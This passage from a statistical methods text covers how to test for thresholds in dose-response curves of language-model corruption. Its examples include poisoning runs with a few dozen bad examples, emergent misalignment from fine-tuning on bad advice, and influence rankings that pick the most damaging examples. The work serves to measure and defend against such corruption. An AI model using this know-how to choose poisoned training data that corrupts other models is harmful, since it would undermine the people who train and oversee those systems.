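Researchers can tell the two patterns apart by training many models at one dose, near the middle of the rise, and plotting their responses as a histogram. A single hump around the average means most models are partly corrupted. Two humps, one near the minimum response and one near the maximum, mean most models are either barely corrupted or almost fully corrupted.

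The standard deviation gives a quick check for all-or-nothing outcomes. If responses lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of p, their standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)), and it reaches this maximum only when every run ends at 0 or 1. Lelle's three runs at 19 examples averaged 0.561, for which the maximum is about 0.50. Their standard deviation was only 0.055, which is evidence against an all-or-nothing outcome at that dose. Lelle's results for another model, Llama 3.2 1B, are harder to classify. With 25 poisoned examples and three seeds, two runs reached about 90% or more and the third reached 30%.

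This check works only near the middle of the curve. At a dose where the average is 2%, almost every run will be near zero under either pattern.

Labeling each run as misaligned or not can also create an all-or-nothing pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein called a model misaligned if its alignment dropped by a statistically significant amount, and three of their 12 open models met that criterion with one seed but not the other. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base dropped 1.34 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.29 with the other, but only the second drop was significant. The histogram should therefore show the measured responses rather than the labels.

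### What three to five runs can show

A few runs can rule out a strict all-or-nothing pattern, because a single run that ends clearly between the two clusters contradicts it. Confirming the pattern is much harder. If runs are equally likely to end in either cluster, three runs will all end in the same one a quarter of the time, and runs at that dose will seem not to vary.

| Runs at one dose | Chance that all land in one cluster, 50/50 split | Same chance, 80/20 split | True standard deviation as a multiple of the measured one (95% interval) |
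|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 1% | 0.76 to 1.5 |

The last column assumes normally distributed responses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same ordinary fine-tuning recipe, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7.

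*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep of 161 runs in which four seeds at the same dose ended between 23% and 99.7%. A range that wide could come from two clusters or one broad peak, and statisticians have two common ways to tell which.

The *dip test* measures how far the results are from any distribution with a single hump. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of the n runs with a response of at most x. The dip is

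D = min over single-humped F of [ max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| ],

the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the single-humped curve that fits it best. The researcher then compares D with the values that samples of the same size from a uniform distribution would produce. For two very tight clusters, D is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs.

With three runs the test has no power. The observed cumulative curve has three steps of height 1/3, and some single-humped distribution always has a cumulative curve that passes through the middle of all three, however the runs are spaced. The dip is therefore always 1/6, whether the three responses are 49%, 50% and 51% or 0%, 1% and 100%.

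Four runs can give a significant result at the 5% level only if they form two pairs and the gap within each pair is less than about a fifth of the gap between the pairs. If each run is equally likely to fall in either cluster, four runs split two and two only 37.5% of the time. Five runs split two and three more often, but the gap between the two runs in the smaller group must then be less than about 7% of the gap between the groups. If runs are equally likely to come from a cluster around 10% or one around 90%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test will detect these well-separated clusters less than one time in five, with either four or five runs.

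The other method fits a *two-component mixture*, which describes the responses as draws from two normal distributions:

f(x) = w · N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w) · N(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where w is the share of runs in the first component and each component has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. This model has five parameters, so three runs cannot determine it and five leave nothing over to check it with. Its likelihood also has no maximum. A component centered exactly on one run fits that run better and better as its standard deviation shrinks toward zero, so fitting software needs a lower limit on σ.

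Even with many runs, a better fit from two normal distributions than from one doesn't prove that the runs form two clusters. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same σ has only one peak unless their means are more than 2σ apart. Misalignment rates that pile up just below 100% form a lopsided peak, which two normal distributions can also fit better than one. Converting the rates to log-odds before fitting reduces this problem.

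### Clusters in a study with hundreds of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied capabilities rather than corruption, and asked why some seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. They trained enough models to see that runs of the same size often fall into two clusters, successes and failures. They concluded that the share of successes can change gradually while a plot of single runs jumps.

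They used four tasks:

| Task | Models | What varied | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Small transformers trained from scratch | Width and depth | 250 |
| Adding long numbers, with the digits reversed | Small transformers trained from scratch | Width and depth | 200 |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Size and share of MMLU in the training data | 80 (20 for some settings of the larger model) |
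| Turning statements into questions | Small transformers trained from scratch | Depth and mix of sentence types | 80 |

The first two tasks tested whether models could handle longer problems than they saw in training. For example, models trained on addition with up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high accuracy.

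Zhao and colleagues compared several summaries of the addition runs. The mode, or most common result, jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs, meaning those with accuracy above 20%, and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers. A researcher who trains a single model per size will usually get a result near the mode and so is likely to see a jump. In the counting task, the researchers found one seed whose accuracy jumped from one size to the next and another whose accuracy rose almost in a straight line, with the same data and settings.

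The MMLU experiment is the closest to a dose–response study, because it varied the share of one kind of data. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then trained the model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 runs scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some runs still scored near 0%, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

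Exact-match accuracy could have created these clusters, for the reasons that apply to any strict metric, so Zhao and colleagues checked a continuous error measure. For the addition and counting tasks they took the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over the test set:

error = (1/|X|) · Σ maxᵢ L(xᵢ | earlier tokens),

where X is the test set, L is the loss on one token, and the maximum runs over the tokens of one answer. This measure changes continuously when the token probabilities do. The addition runs still formed two clusters, though the failures in the counting task spread out into a wide, low hump. On MMLU they used the negative log-likelihood of the answers, and the dip test rejected a single hump at the 10% mixture with p < 0.001. It did so for the question task too. At 5% MMLU, the continuous measure even revealed clusters among the low-scoring runs that accuracy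 had hidden. The ordinary training loss had a single smooth hump, so the clusters were not just a general effect of different seeds.

Some effects of model size were abrupt. One-layer models never learned to count past their training length, however wide they were. In the addition task, the cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers or two attention heads, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A dose–response curve for corruption could likewise have a minimum dose below which no run is ever corrupted. Showing this would be difficult, because 0 corrupted runs out of 80 is still compatible with a true corruption rate of 4.5%.

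In the question task, average accuracy rose sharply, to about 80%, once 10% of the relevant sentences favored the correct grammatical rule. Individual runs at that point scored either 0% or 80–100%, so the average can rise sharply even when the runs form separate clusters. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider because the share of successful runs dipped, even though the accuracy of those runs kept rising. A dose–response curve that rises and falls, like the one Clarke and colleagues found, could in principle do so for the same reason.

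### Where the variation comes from

In Lelle's experiments, one seed controlled the choice of poisoned examples, the initialization and the data order. Lelle attributes the wide spread between 18 and 22 examples to the choice of examples, but all three changed together, so the results can't show which one caused the spread.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two of these sources. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with every combination of 25 initializations of its final layer and 25 data orders, a total of 625 runs on each of three small datasets. On a test of recognizing paraphrases, the standard deviation of all the scores was 0.061. It averaged 0.058 with the initialization held fixed and 0.059 with the data order held fixed. Fixing either one therefore removed at most about a tenth of the variance, so most of it came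 from how the two combined. On two of the datasets the scores had two peaks, one made up of runs that had failed to learn.

By these numbers, a study that varies only one of the two sources may still capture most of the spread. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, accidentally varied only the initialization, because a software setting gave all three seeds the same data order. The paper therefore describes its standard deviations as lower bounds.

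Fine-tuning studies usually leave out another source of variation, the pretrained model itself. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each on a new geometry task. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on unfamiliar cases ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for models on the border between success and failure. This study, too, measured generalization rather than corruption, but it suggests that a threshold measured on copies of one pretrained model may not hold for another model trained in the same way.

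The amount of variation can also depend on the dose. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data with either no unsafe images or 1.2%, using five training seeds for each dose. They generated 10,000 images from every model with each of five sampling seeds. The share of unsafe images averaged 17.7% at the zero dose and 21.8% at the higher one, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 0.65 points. Someone who measured the spread only at 1.2% would have badly underestimated it at zero. The difference between the doses remains if we treat each training seed as a single observation, though the interval at zero becomes more than twice as wide. Friedrich and colleagues also divide the variance between training and sampling seeds, but the first row and first column are identical in both of their published grids, so that division may rest on a copying error.

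The seed may matter little at doses far from a transition. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five runs per setting and found that fine-tuning always made the models more harmful. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some apparent variation between runs is only noise from testing. If each model gives N independent answers and r is a model's true rate of bad answers, then

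observed variance = variance of r between runs + average of r(1 − r)/N.

With a rate of 50% and 50 answers, the second term alone gives a standard deviation of 7 points. This noise can look like a real difference between runs, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* when they fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the training data better was also more aligned. The largest gap in alignment between such pairs shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, and they found no schedule that led to a clearly safer outcome. The opposite mistake is to measure only this noise and leave out real differences between runs. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates cover variation in the test data but not the full variation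 between fine-tuning runs.

### Which bad examples go in

Two training sets with the same number of bad examples can differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model's weights with the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. For each selection of examples, they trained 12 models, using four initializations and three data orders.

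Training on different selections of 5% of the data, about 295 examples, gave misalignment rates of 20% for some selections and up to 60% for others. A dose–response curve would place all of these models at the same dose. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The researchers used a ranking to make these selections as different as possible, so the contrast is much larger than chance would produce. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate. The range from 20% to 60% shows how much the choice of examples can matter. It is more relevant to an attacker who picks the examples, or to a study whose low and high doses come from different sources, than to a study that samples at random.

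The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores for two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was often 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. A set of examples that has an unusually strong effect on one model may therefore have only an ordinary effect on another.

The random choice of bad examples matters more at small doses, because differences among a few examples are less likely to average out. Suppose the examples' strengths have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model becomes corrupted exactly when their total strength reaches 20. The total strength of 20 random examples has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or 2.2. Averaging over many draws turns the jump into a smooth rise about 6 examples wide, or 29% of the critical dose. If the critical total were 250,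 the rise would be about 20 examples wide, or only 8% of the critical dose. An experiment with a few dozen bad examples can therefore blur a real jump that would still look sharp in an experiment with hundreds.

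## Statistical tests for a jump, a kink or a smooth sigmoid

Runs at the same dose can differ by 20 points or more, so a gap between two plotted results is poor evidence of a threshold. To test for a threshold, the researcher fits one curve with a break and one without, then checks whether the break improves the fit by more than chance would. The result depends on which smooth curve is used for comparison and on whether the researcher knew in advance where the break would be.

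### The rival curves

Suppose run i, at dose dᵢ, gives kᵢ bad answers out of nᵢ. These are the usual candidates for the expected response R(d):

| Curve | R(d) | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | R₀ + s·d | 2 |
| Hinge (a kink) | R₀ + s·max(0, d − t) | 3 |
| Step (a jump) | R₀ below t, R₀ + A from t on | 3 |
| Logistic | R₀ + A/(1 + e^(−b(d − m))) | 4 |
| Hill | R₀ + A·dʰ/(dʰ + mʰ) | 4 |

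The Hill curve comes from pharmacology. It is a logistic in ln d with slope h, but it also has a value at a dose of zero. The *log-likelihood* measures how well a curve predicts the counts, and fitting a curve means choosing the parameters that make it as large as possible:

ℓ = Σ [kᵢ ln R(dᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − R(dᵢ))].

This formula assumes that all the answers are independent, but answers from one run share a model. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same run, then a run's measured rate has the variance

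R(1 − R)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

In the finer of Lelle's two sweeps, the variance between runs at the same dose was about seven times what independent answers would produce. That makes ρ, the correlation between answers from the same run, about 0.10, so the 60 answers from one run carry as much information about the curve as nine independent answers. A *beta-binomial* model includes ρ in the likelihood. A simpler fix is to treat each run's rate as one observation.

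Answers to related questions are not independent. Kaplan asks each test question in six wordings and computes uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings.

Researchers should check that the fitted curves follow the data before comparing them, because a test between a step and a logistic is of little use when neither has the right shape. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports such a case from *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal state, with the strength of the addition as the dose. The response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and collapsed to about zero at 43. A four-parameter logistic fitted to these results was a falling curve with its midpoint at 37, beyond the rise. The paper also compared the midpoint in two settings. It moved up by 20.4 according to the fitted curves, but down by 3.6 when measured by the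 doses at which the response actually crossed one half.

### Why data can refute a step but not prove one

As b grows, the logistic approaches the step. A steep enough logistic can therefore match the best step on any set of doses, so the best logistic's log-likelihood is never lower than the best step's.

This has a consequence for *AIC*, the Akaike information criterion, which many researchers use to choose between curves:

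AIC = 2p − 2ℓ,

where p is the number of free parameters and a lower value is better. The step has one parameter fewer than the logistic and can at best equal its log-likelihood. Its AIC can therefore be at most 2 points lower, no matter how many runs the researcher adds, and a difference of 2 is about the smallest that anyone takes seriously. In the other direction there is no limit. If the response really climbs through several doses, the logistic can win by hundreds of points.

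Lelle's coarse sweep had almost no successes at 10 poisoned examples and only successes at 25, which is the best case for a step. Yet a logistic with a free baseline and a ceiling of 100% fits these data with a log-likelihood within 0.3 of the step's at every slope from about 0.6 per example upward. The likelihood rises as the curve gets steeper, then levels off and stays level however steep the curve becomes. Such data support only the claim that the curve is steeper than about 0.6 per example in these runs.

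### The formal version, for a few distinct values

Economists face this problem when they test for a jump at a known cutoff in a variable with few distinct values, such as age in whole years. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, note that if the curve can take any shape between the two values nearest the cutoff, a jump of any size is possible, even with unlimited data. No confidence interval can then be both valid and informative.

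They get around this by assuming a limit K on the curve's second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes. Over a stretch of length L, such a curve can stray at most K·L²/8 from the straight line between its endpoints. Researchers can use this bound to choose K. If they believe that a dose–response curve strays at most 5 points from a straight line over any 5 examples, they would set K = 8 × 5/25, or 1.6 points per example squared.

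To estimate a jump at t, we can extend a line through the two nearest doses on each side and measure the gap between the lines. If the line on one side passes through doses x₁ and x₂, it can miss the true curve at t by at most

(K/2) · |t − x₁| · |t − x₂|.

In Lelle's coarse sweep, the nearest doses are 5 and 10 below a possible jump and 25 and 50 above it. For a jump at 17.5, halfway between 10 and 25, the two errors can add up to 169K, or 270 points with K at 1.6, so a measured gap of nearly 100 points is no evidence of a jump. In the finer sweep, the doses nearest a jump between 19 and 20 are 18, 19, 20 and 21, and the possible error shrinks to 0.75K, or 1.2 points. With doses this close together, curvature adds almost no error, leaving only the noise between runs.

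The data can show that the chosen curvature bound K is too small, if the points curve more than K allows, but they cannot show that K is large enough, because the curve might bend sharply between two doses. Kolesár and Rothe recommend reporting results for a range of K values.

They also show what happens when researchers fit a simple curve and ignore its errors. Using wage records for about 170,000 American men, they tested for a jump in log wages at age 40, where nothing special happens. Straight lines fitted to everyone below 40 and everyone above it produced a false drop of 0.14, or about 13% of wages. In repeated samples of 10,000 men, the standard 95% confidence interval almost never included the true value of zero. More data had only made the wrong estimate more precise. Restricting the lines to men within five years of 40 cut the false drop to 0.008.

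Researchers often try to fix this by clustering the standard errors by the variable on the horizontal axis, which in a dose–response study is dose. Kolesár and Rothe found that this often makes the intervals narrower, and that some of their nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only about 60% of the time. Clustering by run, however, is usually right, because a run is what the researcher independently repeats.

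### When nobody knows where the break is

In a dose–response study the researcher usually finds the break by searching, and that invalidates the ordinary test.

Write the curve with a jump as

R(d) = S(d) + δ · 1[d ≥ t],

where S is a smooth curve, δ is the size of the jump, and 1[d ≥ t] equals 1 from dose t on and 0 before it. The null hypothesis says that δ is zero. The standard *likelihood-ratio test* computes LR = 2(ℓ with jump − ℓ without jump) and compares it with a chi-square distribution. The theory behind that comparison needs every parameter to have a definite value under the null hypothesis. But if δ is zero, t drops out of the formula. A jump of size zero has no location.

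Statisticians call t a nuisance parameter that is present only under the alternative. In this setting, the likelihood ratio does not have its usual chi-square distribution (*Admissibility of the likelihood ratio test*, 1996). Robert Davies wrote about such parameters in 1977 and 1987, and extended his results to linear models with an unknown amount of noise in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (2002).

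In practice, a search over t amounts to running many tests and keeping the best. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how to allow for this. The *maximum statistic* is

T = max over t of LR(t),

and the researcher compares it with the distribution of a maximum. For a break in a single parameter, with many observations and a search over the middle 70% of them, the 5% critical value is nearly 9. For a break at a location fixed in advance it is 3.84. Someone who searched and then used 3.84 anyway would report a break in data without one about a third of the time.

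The search for a break has to exclude the ends of the dose range, because a break next to the last dose leaves too few observations beyond it. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, which runs this kind of test, cites Andrews's advice to exclude 15% at each end when there is no better guide. That rule suits long series of economic data. With five doses, requiring two on each side of the break leaves only two possible locations. The steepest rise in Ouyang and colleagues' study, in the law models, lies between the last two doses, so such a test would exclude it.

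Taking the maximum is only one option. *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative* (Andrews and Ploberger, 1994) shows that the classical tests are no longer guaranteed to be the most powerful here, and derives tests that maximize a weighted average of power instead. A researcher with prior reasons to expect the break in a certain range can give that range more weight.

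Accounting for the search for a threshold's location can cast doubt on a published result. In *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, Hansen (1996) developed a way to approximate the test statistic's correct distribution by simulation. He applied it to a threshold that an earlier study had reported in the growth of US national output, and found that sampling variation might explain it.

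O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that tabulated critical values perform poorly when the amount of noise changes along the series, while critical values simulated from the data do well. Noise in poisoning experiments changes a lot. The standard deviation between Lelle's runs was 22 points with 22 poisoned examples and 2 points with 23.

A break that passes such a test may still not be the threshold of interest. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) measured a timing signal on shared language-model servers as the overlap with competing load increased. Across 120 runs, a straight line explained 1% of the variation and two separate segments explained 54%. But the best break was at an overlap of zero, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.113, and the first "segment" was the average of the 15 runs with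 no overlap. The researchers had decided beforehand not to count a break as a threshold inside the tested range if its interval touched the edge of that range. They concluded that the signal differs between an idle and a busy server but does not collapse at a critical load. Studies of corruption also risk mistaking a difference between zero and nonzero doses for a threshold when their zero dose is a model without any fine-tuning.

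### A straight line is too easy to beat

Many tests for a threshold compare the fit of a broken line with that of a straight one. This is the wrong comparison for corruption, because a rate that starts near 0% and ends near 100% has to bend. A broken line will fit any sigmoid better than a straight line does, so the test will favor a threshold even when the curve is smooth.

A researcher who tests only a straight line and a step can report a threshold where the underlying curve has no jump. The steep sigmoid from the table of four invented curves is an example. At doses of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, its noise-free responses are 2%, 2%, 3%, 21%, 71% and 81%. A straight line explains 82% of the variation in these responses. A step between 30% and 40% explains 95%, and its AIC is about 6 points better.

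The null hypothesis should be the best smooth curve a skeptic could propose, at minimum a logistic or Hill curve with its baseline and ceiling estimated from the data.

### A test by simulation

A *parametric bootstrap* produces critical values for a jump on top of a logistic curve by simulating experiments in which the smooth curve is true. No table gives these values for seven doses with three runs each. The steps below are for a sweep with several runs per dose.

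1. Fit the smooth sigmoid to the real data, along with ρ, the correlation between answers from the same run.
2. Add a jump at each allowed location in turn, refit all the parameters, and record the largest likelihood ratio, T.
3. Simulate a new experiment with the same doses and the same number of runs. For each run, first draw its true rate from the fitted distribution around the sigmoid, then draw its answers at that rate.
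4. Put the simulated experiment through steps 1 and 2, including the whole search for the best location, and record its largest likelihood ratio, T*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 999 times.
6. Compute p = (1 + the number of simulations with T* ≥ T)/(1 + the number of simulations).

The third step matters most because a simulation that draws every answer independently produces runs that agree too well, so real runs will seem to jump. Simulating whole runs gives the artificial experiments the same scatter as the real one. If the noise differs between doses, the simulation should let ρ differ too.

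The fourth step accounts for the search by finding the strongest break in each artificial experiment in the same way as in the real one.

On a coarse sweep like Lelle's, the test rightly does not report a jump. The best-fitting sigmoid is nearly vertical between 10 and 25 examples, so every simulated experiment also leaps there, and the real leap looks ordinary. To report a jump with any confidence, the experiment needs doses inside the rise, where a sigmoid would produce intermediate values.

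A small p-value means only that a logistic curve with this kind of scatter would seldom produce such a large T. A smooth but asymmetric curve, with a slow start and a fast finish, could still produce one. Repeating the test with a Hill curve, and with the steepest sigmoid that still fits the data reasonably well, shows how much the result depends on the original choice of null.

### AIC and Bayesian comparison at five to seven doses

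AIC looks like a way around all this, since it needs no critical values. But its penalty of 2 per parameter is an approximation for large samples. A corrected version, AICc, adds

2q(q + 1)/(N − q − 1),

where q counts all the parameters, including the size of the noise, and N is the number of independent observations. In a dose–response study N is the number of runs. The extra penalty is enormous for a typical small sweep:

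| Runs | Straight line | Hinge or step | Logistic or Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | undefined | undefined |
| 6 | 12 | 40 | undefined |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In the noiseless example above, with six observations, AIC favors the step by 6 points, while AICc favors the straight line by 22. Both choices are wrong, and AICc can't select the correct curve because it is undefined for that curve.

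Extra runs at the same doses solve only part of the problem, because five doses give five averages however many runs each one includes. A four-parameter logistic and a hinge with a sloping first segment each leave only one degree of freedom for testing whether the shape is wrong. Several curves will usually fit about equally well, and their AIC ranking will then depend on small chance variations in the averages.

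A Bayesian comparison has a different weakness. The *Bayes factor* for a step over a logistic is the probability of the data under the step divided by their probability under the logistic, with each averaged over a prior distribution for its parameters. For the logistic, that includes a prior for the slope b. Lelle's coarse sweep rules out gentle slopes and is indifferent between steep ones, so the Bayes factor mostly reflects how much of the prior sits on gentle slopes. With the same flat prior for the location of either curve, we get roughly these values:

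| Prior for the logistic slope b (per example) | Bayes factor for the step |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 1.2 |
| Uniform in ln b, from 0.01 to 10 | 3 |
| Uniform in ln b, from 0.01 to 1 | 20 |

All three rows use the same data, but by the usual conventions the Bayes factor in the first row is no evidence for a jump and the one in the last row is strong evidence. The last prior rules out smooth curves steeper than 1 per example, which is the same kind of outside assumption as Kolesár and Rothe's K. Making this assumption is fine if the paper states it, but reporting only the Bayes factor hides it.

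### Step against logistic in Lelle's finer sweep

The finer sweep has 30 runs at ten doses, enough to compare the fits properly. The fits below use least squares and treat each run's success rate as one observation. To favor the step, the logistic has a fixed floor of 0% and ceiling of 100%, so it can't approximate a step between two intermediate levels.

| Curve | Best fit | Typical miss (points) | AIC above the best |
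|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.6 points per example | 5.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | midpoint 18.0, slope 0.36 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Hinge | flat to 15.9, then 8.0 points per example | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Step | from 41% to 81% between 19 and 20 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

("Typical miss" is the root-mean-square distance between the curve and the ten dose averages.)

The step model is clearly worse than the logistic. The difference of 11.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 300 to 1 after the penalty for parameters. If we had treated the 1,800 answers as independent, the difference would have been 66, or odds of more than 100 trillion to one. The conclusion is the same here, but that exaggeration would matter in a closer comparison. Even 11.4 may be somewhat too high, because Lelle used the same three seeds at every dose, so runs sharing a seed began from the same initial weights.

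The other three curves, the straight line, the hinge and the logistic, are tied. The line ranks first only because the doses from 15 to 24 all lie on the rise. Extended to zero poison, it predicts a success rate of minus 88%. Distinguishing between them would require runs with 11 to 14 examples, where the hinge stays flat and the logistic keeps falling as the dose decreases.

Smaller jumps are harder to rule out. If success is modeled as a straight-line rise plus one upward jump, the best place for the jump is again between 19 and 20, with an estimated size of 11 points and a 95% interval from −12 to 34. This interval doesn't account for the search for the best place, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data provide no evidence for such a jump, but they are consistent with one of 30 points. When a test finds no effect, Kaplan routinely states how large an effect the test could have missed,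 and papers that report "no threshold" should do the same.

### A threshold that more data did not confirm

Published work rarely shows both a suggestive pilot and its disappointing follow-up, but *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports both in full. Each simulation puts ten AI characters in a residential facility where an authority figure becomes steadily more coercive. The dose is the share of characters instructed to refuse harm and protect the vulnerable, rather than bad training data. One response is an index of "collective pathology", based on keyword counts, that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. A second index, "dissociation", rises with monologue and protective speech and falls with sexual content.

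The pilot covered eleven shares from 0% to 100%, with two runs at each, in Japanese. It suggested several hypotheses, among them a threshold. The main experiment then ran 15 simulations at each of five shares in Japanese and English and confirmed none of them. (It found instead that the instruction reduced pathology in English and increased it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire".)

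The pilot was unlikely to locate a threshold. In the main experiment, Japanese runs at the same share had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.2 on the pathology index. An average of two such runs has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.5, and the whole change from a 0% to a 100% share was 1.5. Eleven averages with that much noise will almost always show an apparent break.

Fukui then tested for a threshold in a larger study of 1,174 runs in 16 languages, at shares of 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%. The preregistered criterion for a threshold was that a line with a kink at 50% had to fit better than a straight line by more than 2 AIC points. Neither outcome met this criterion, with differences of 1.5 for pathology and −1.9 for dissociation. Fukui concludes that the relationship is gradual and that "there is no safe dose".

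Fixing the kink's location in advance was good practice. It avoids the missing-location problem and lets us convert the AIC differences into ordinary tests. The kink adds one parameter, so the likelihood-ratio statistic equals the AIC difference plus 2. The criterion of an AIC difference of 2 therefore corresponds to p = 0.046, close to the usual 5% test. The dissociation result corresponds to p = 0.75, which is no sign of a kink, and the pathology result to p = 0.06, which narrowly misses the criterion.

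A test that fixes the kink at one dose can miss a kink at another. In the first experiment's Japanese runs, half of the total rise in pathology came between 80% and 100%, but a test for curvature in those runs found nothing significant. Letting a line bend at 50% would only slightly improve its fit to data with a kink at 80%. Pooling the languages could also hide a kink. Pathology fell with the dose in eight of the 16 languages and rose or stayed level in the other eight, so bends in opposite directions could cancel if one line is fitted to all of them.

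The evidence justifies dropping the pilot's threshold, but the test doesn't establish that there is "no safe dose." Finding that the alternatives fit no better than a straight line doesn't show that the line is right, particularly near zero, since the larger study tested no share between 0% and 30%.

### What ecologists found when they looked for thresholds

Ecology has tested for thresholds on a much larger scale, because environmental policy often assumes that ecosystems tolerate pressure up to some limit and then change abruptly. In a reply to critics, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) defended an analysis that pooled 36 meta-analyses, with 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertilizer, fishing and other pressures. In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. The dip test detected no separate clusters of responses in any of them. In eight, the spread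 of the responses changed significantly as the pressure increased, but only three of those changes looked like a new kind of response appearing above some level of pressure.

They also ran their tests on simulated data with known thresholds. The tests usually found the thresholds when the data had no noise. With moderate noise, the dip test lost all its power, and the test for a change in spread quickly lost power unless every simulated ecosystem had its threshold at the same place. So the real ecosystems might have had thresholds that this method could not detect. The ecologists concluded that if thresholds are this hard to find in the largest collection of data available, policy should not depend on knowing where they are.

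Other ecologists objected that long studies of individual lakes, reefs and forests have documented abrupt shifts, and that pooling the data hides them because each ecosystem shifts at a different point. They argued that people manage a resource more carefully when they know a threshold may exist, even if they don't know where it is, and that a society can agree on acceptable limits whether or not there is a threshold. Hillebrand and colleagues answered that setting limits is also a problem, because of political power relations and because people are tempted to use up whatever a limit allows.

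The two sides disagree more about policy than about statistics. Both accept that variation between cases can hide a threshold in pooled data, which is a good reason not to combine results from different models when testing for one. In Lelle's experiments, the success rate passed 50% at about 18 poisoned examples in the smaller Qwen model and at fewer than 10 in the larger one. Even if the rate had jumped suddenly in both models, the pooled curve would have risen in two steps, and with a dozen models it would have looked like a steady rise.

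## Confidence intervals for the location and steepness of a transition

Papers on model corruption usually give a threshold as a single number, such as 250 documents or 25% bad data. That number is an estimate from a few trained models, and another set of runs would have given a different one. A 95% confidence interval shows how different it could be. Intervals computed this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, and the actual percentage is the method's *coverage*. A threshold needs one interval for where the response rises and another for how steeply it rises, though the interval for steepness often has no upper limit.

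### What 1,200 answers are worth

Suppose a researcher trains three models at one dose and collects 400 answers from each. The independent units are the three runs, not the 1,200 answers. With n answers per run and a correlation of ρ between answers from the same run, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, about the value in Lelle's finer sweep, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.1 = 40.9, so the 1,200 answers carry as much information as 1,200/40.9, or about 29, independent answers. Asking more questions in each run barely helps, because a run can't carry more information than 1/ρ = 10 independent answers, which limits three runs to 30.

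For a measured rate of 20%, the usual formula gives a margin of ±2.3 points, and the design effect widens it to ±14.5. This wider margin applies only if the researcher knows ρ. If the researcher has to estimate the spread from the three runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30 (using the t distribution with two degrees of freedom), and the margin grows to about ±32 points, which is larger than the rate.

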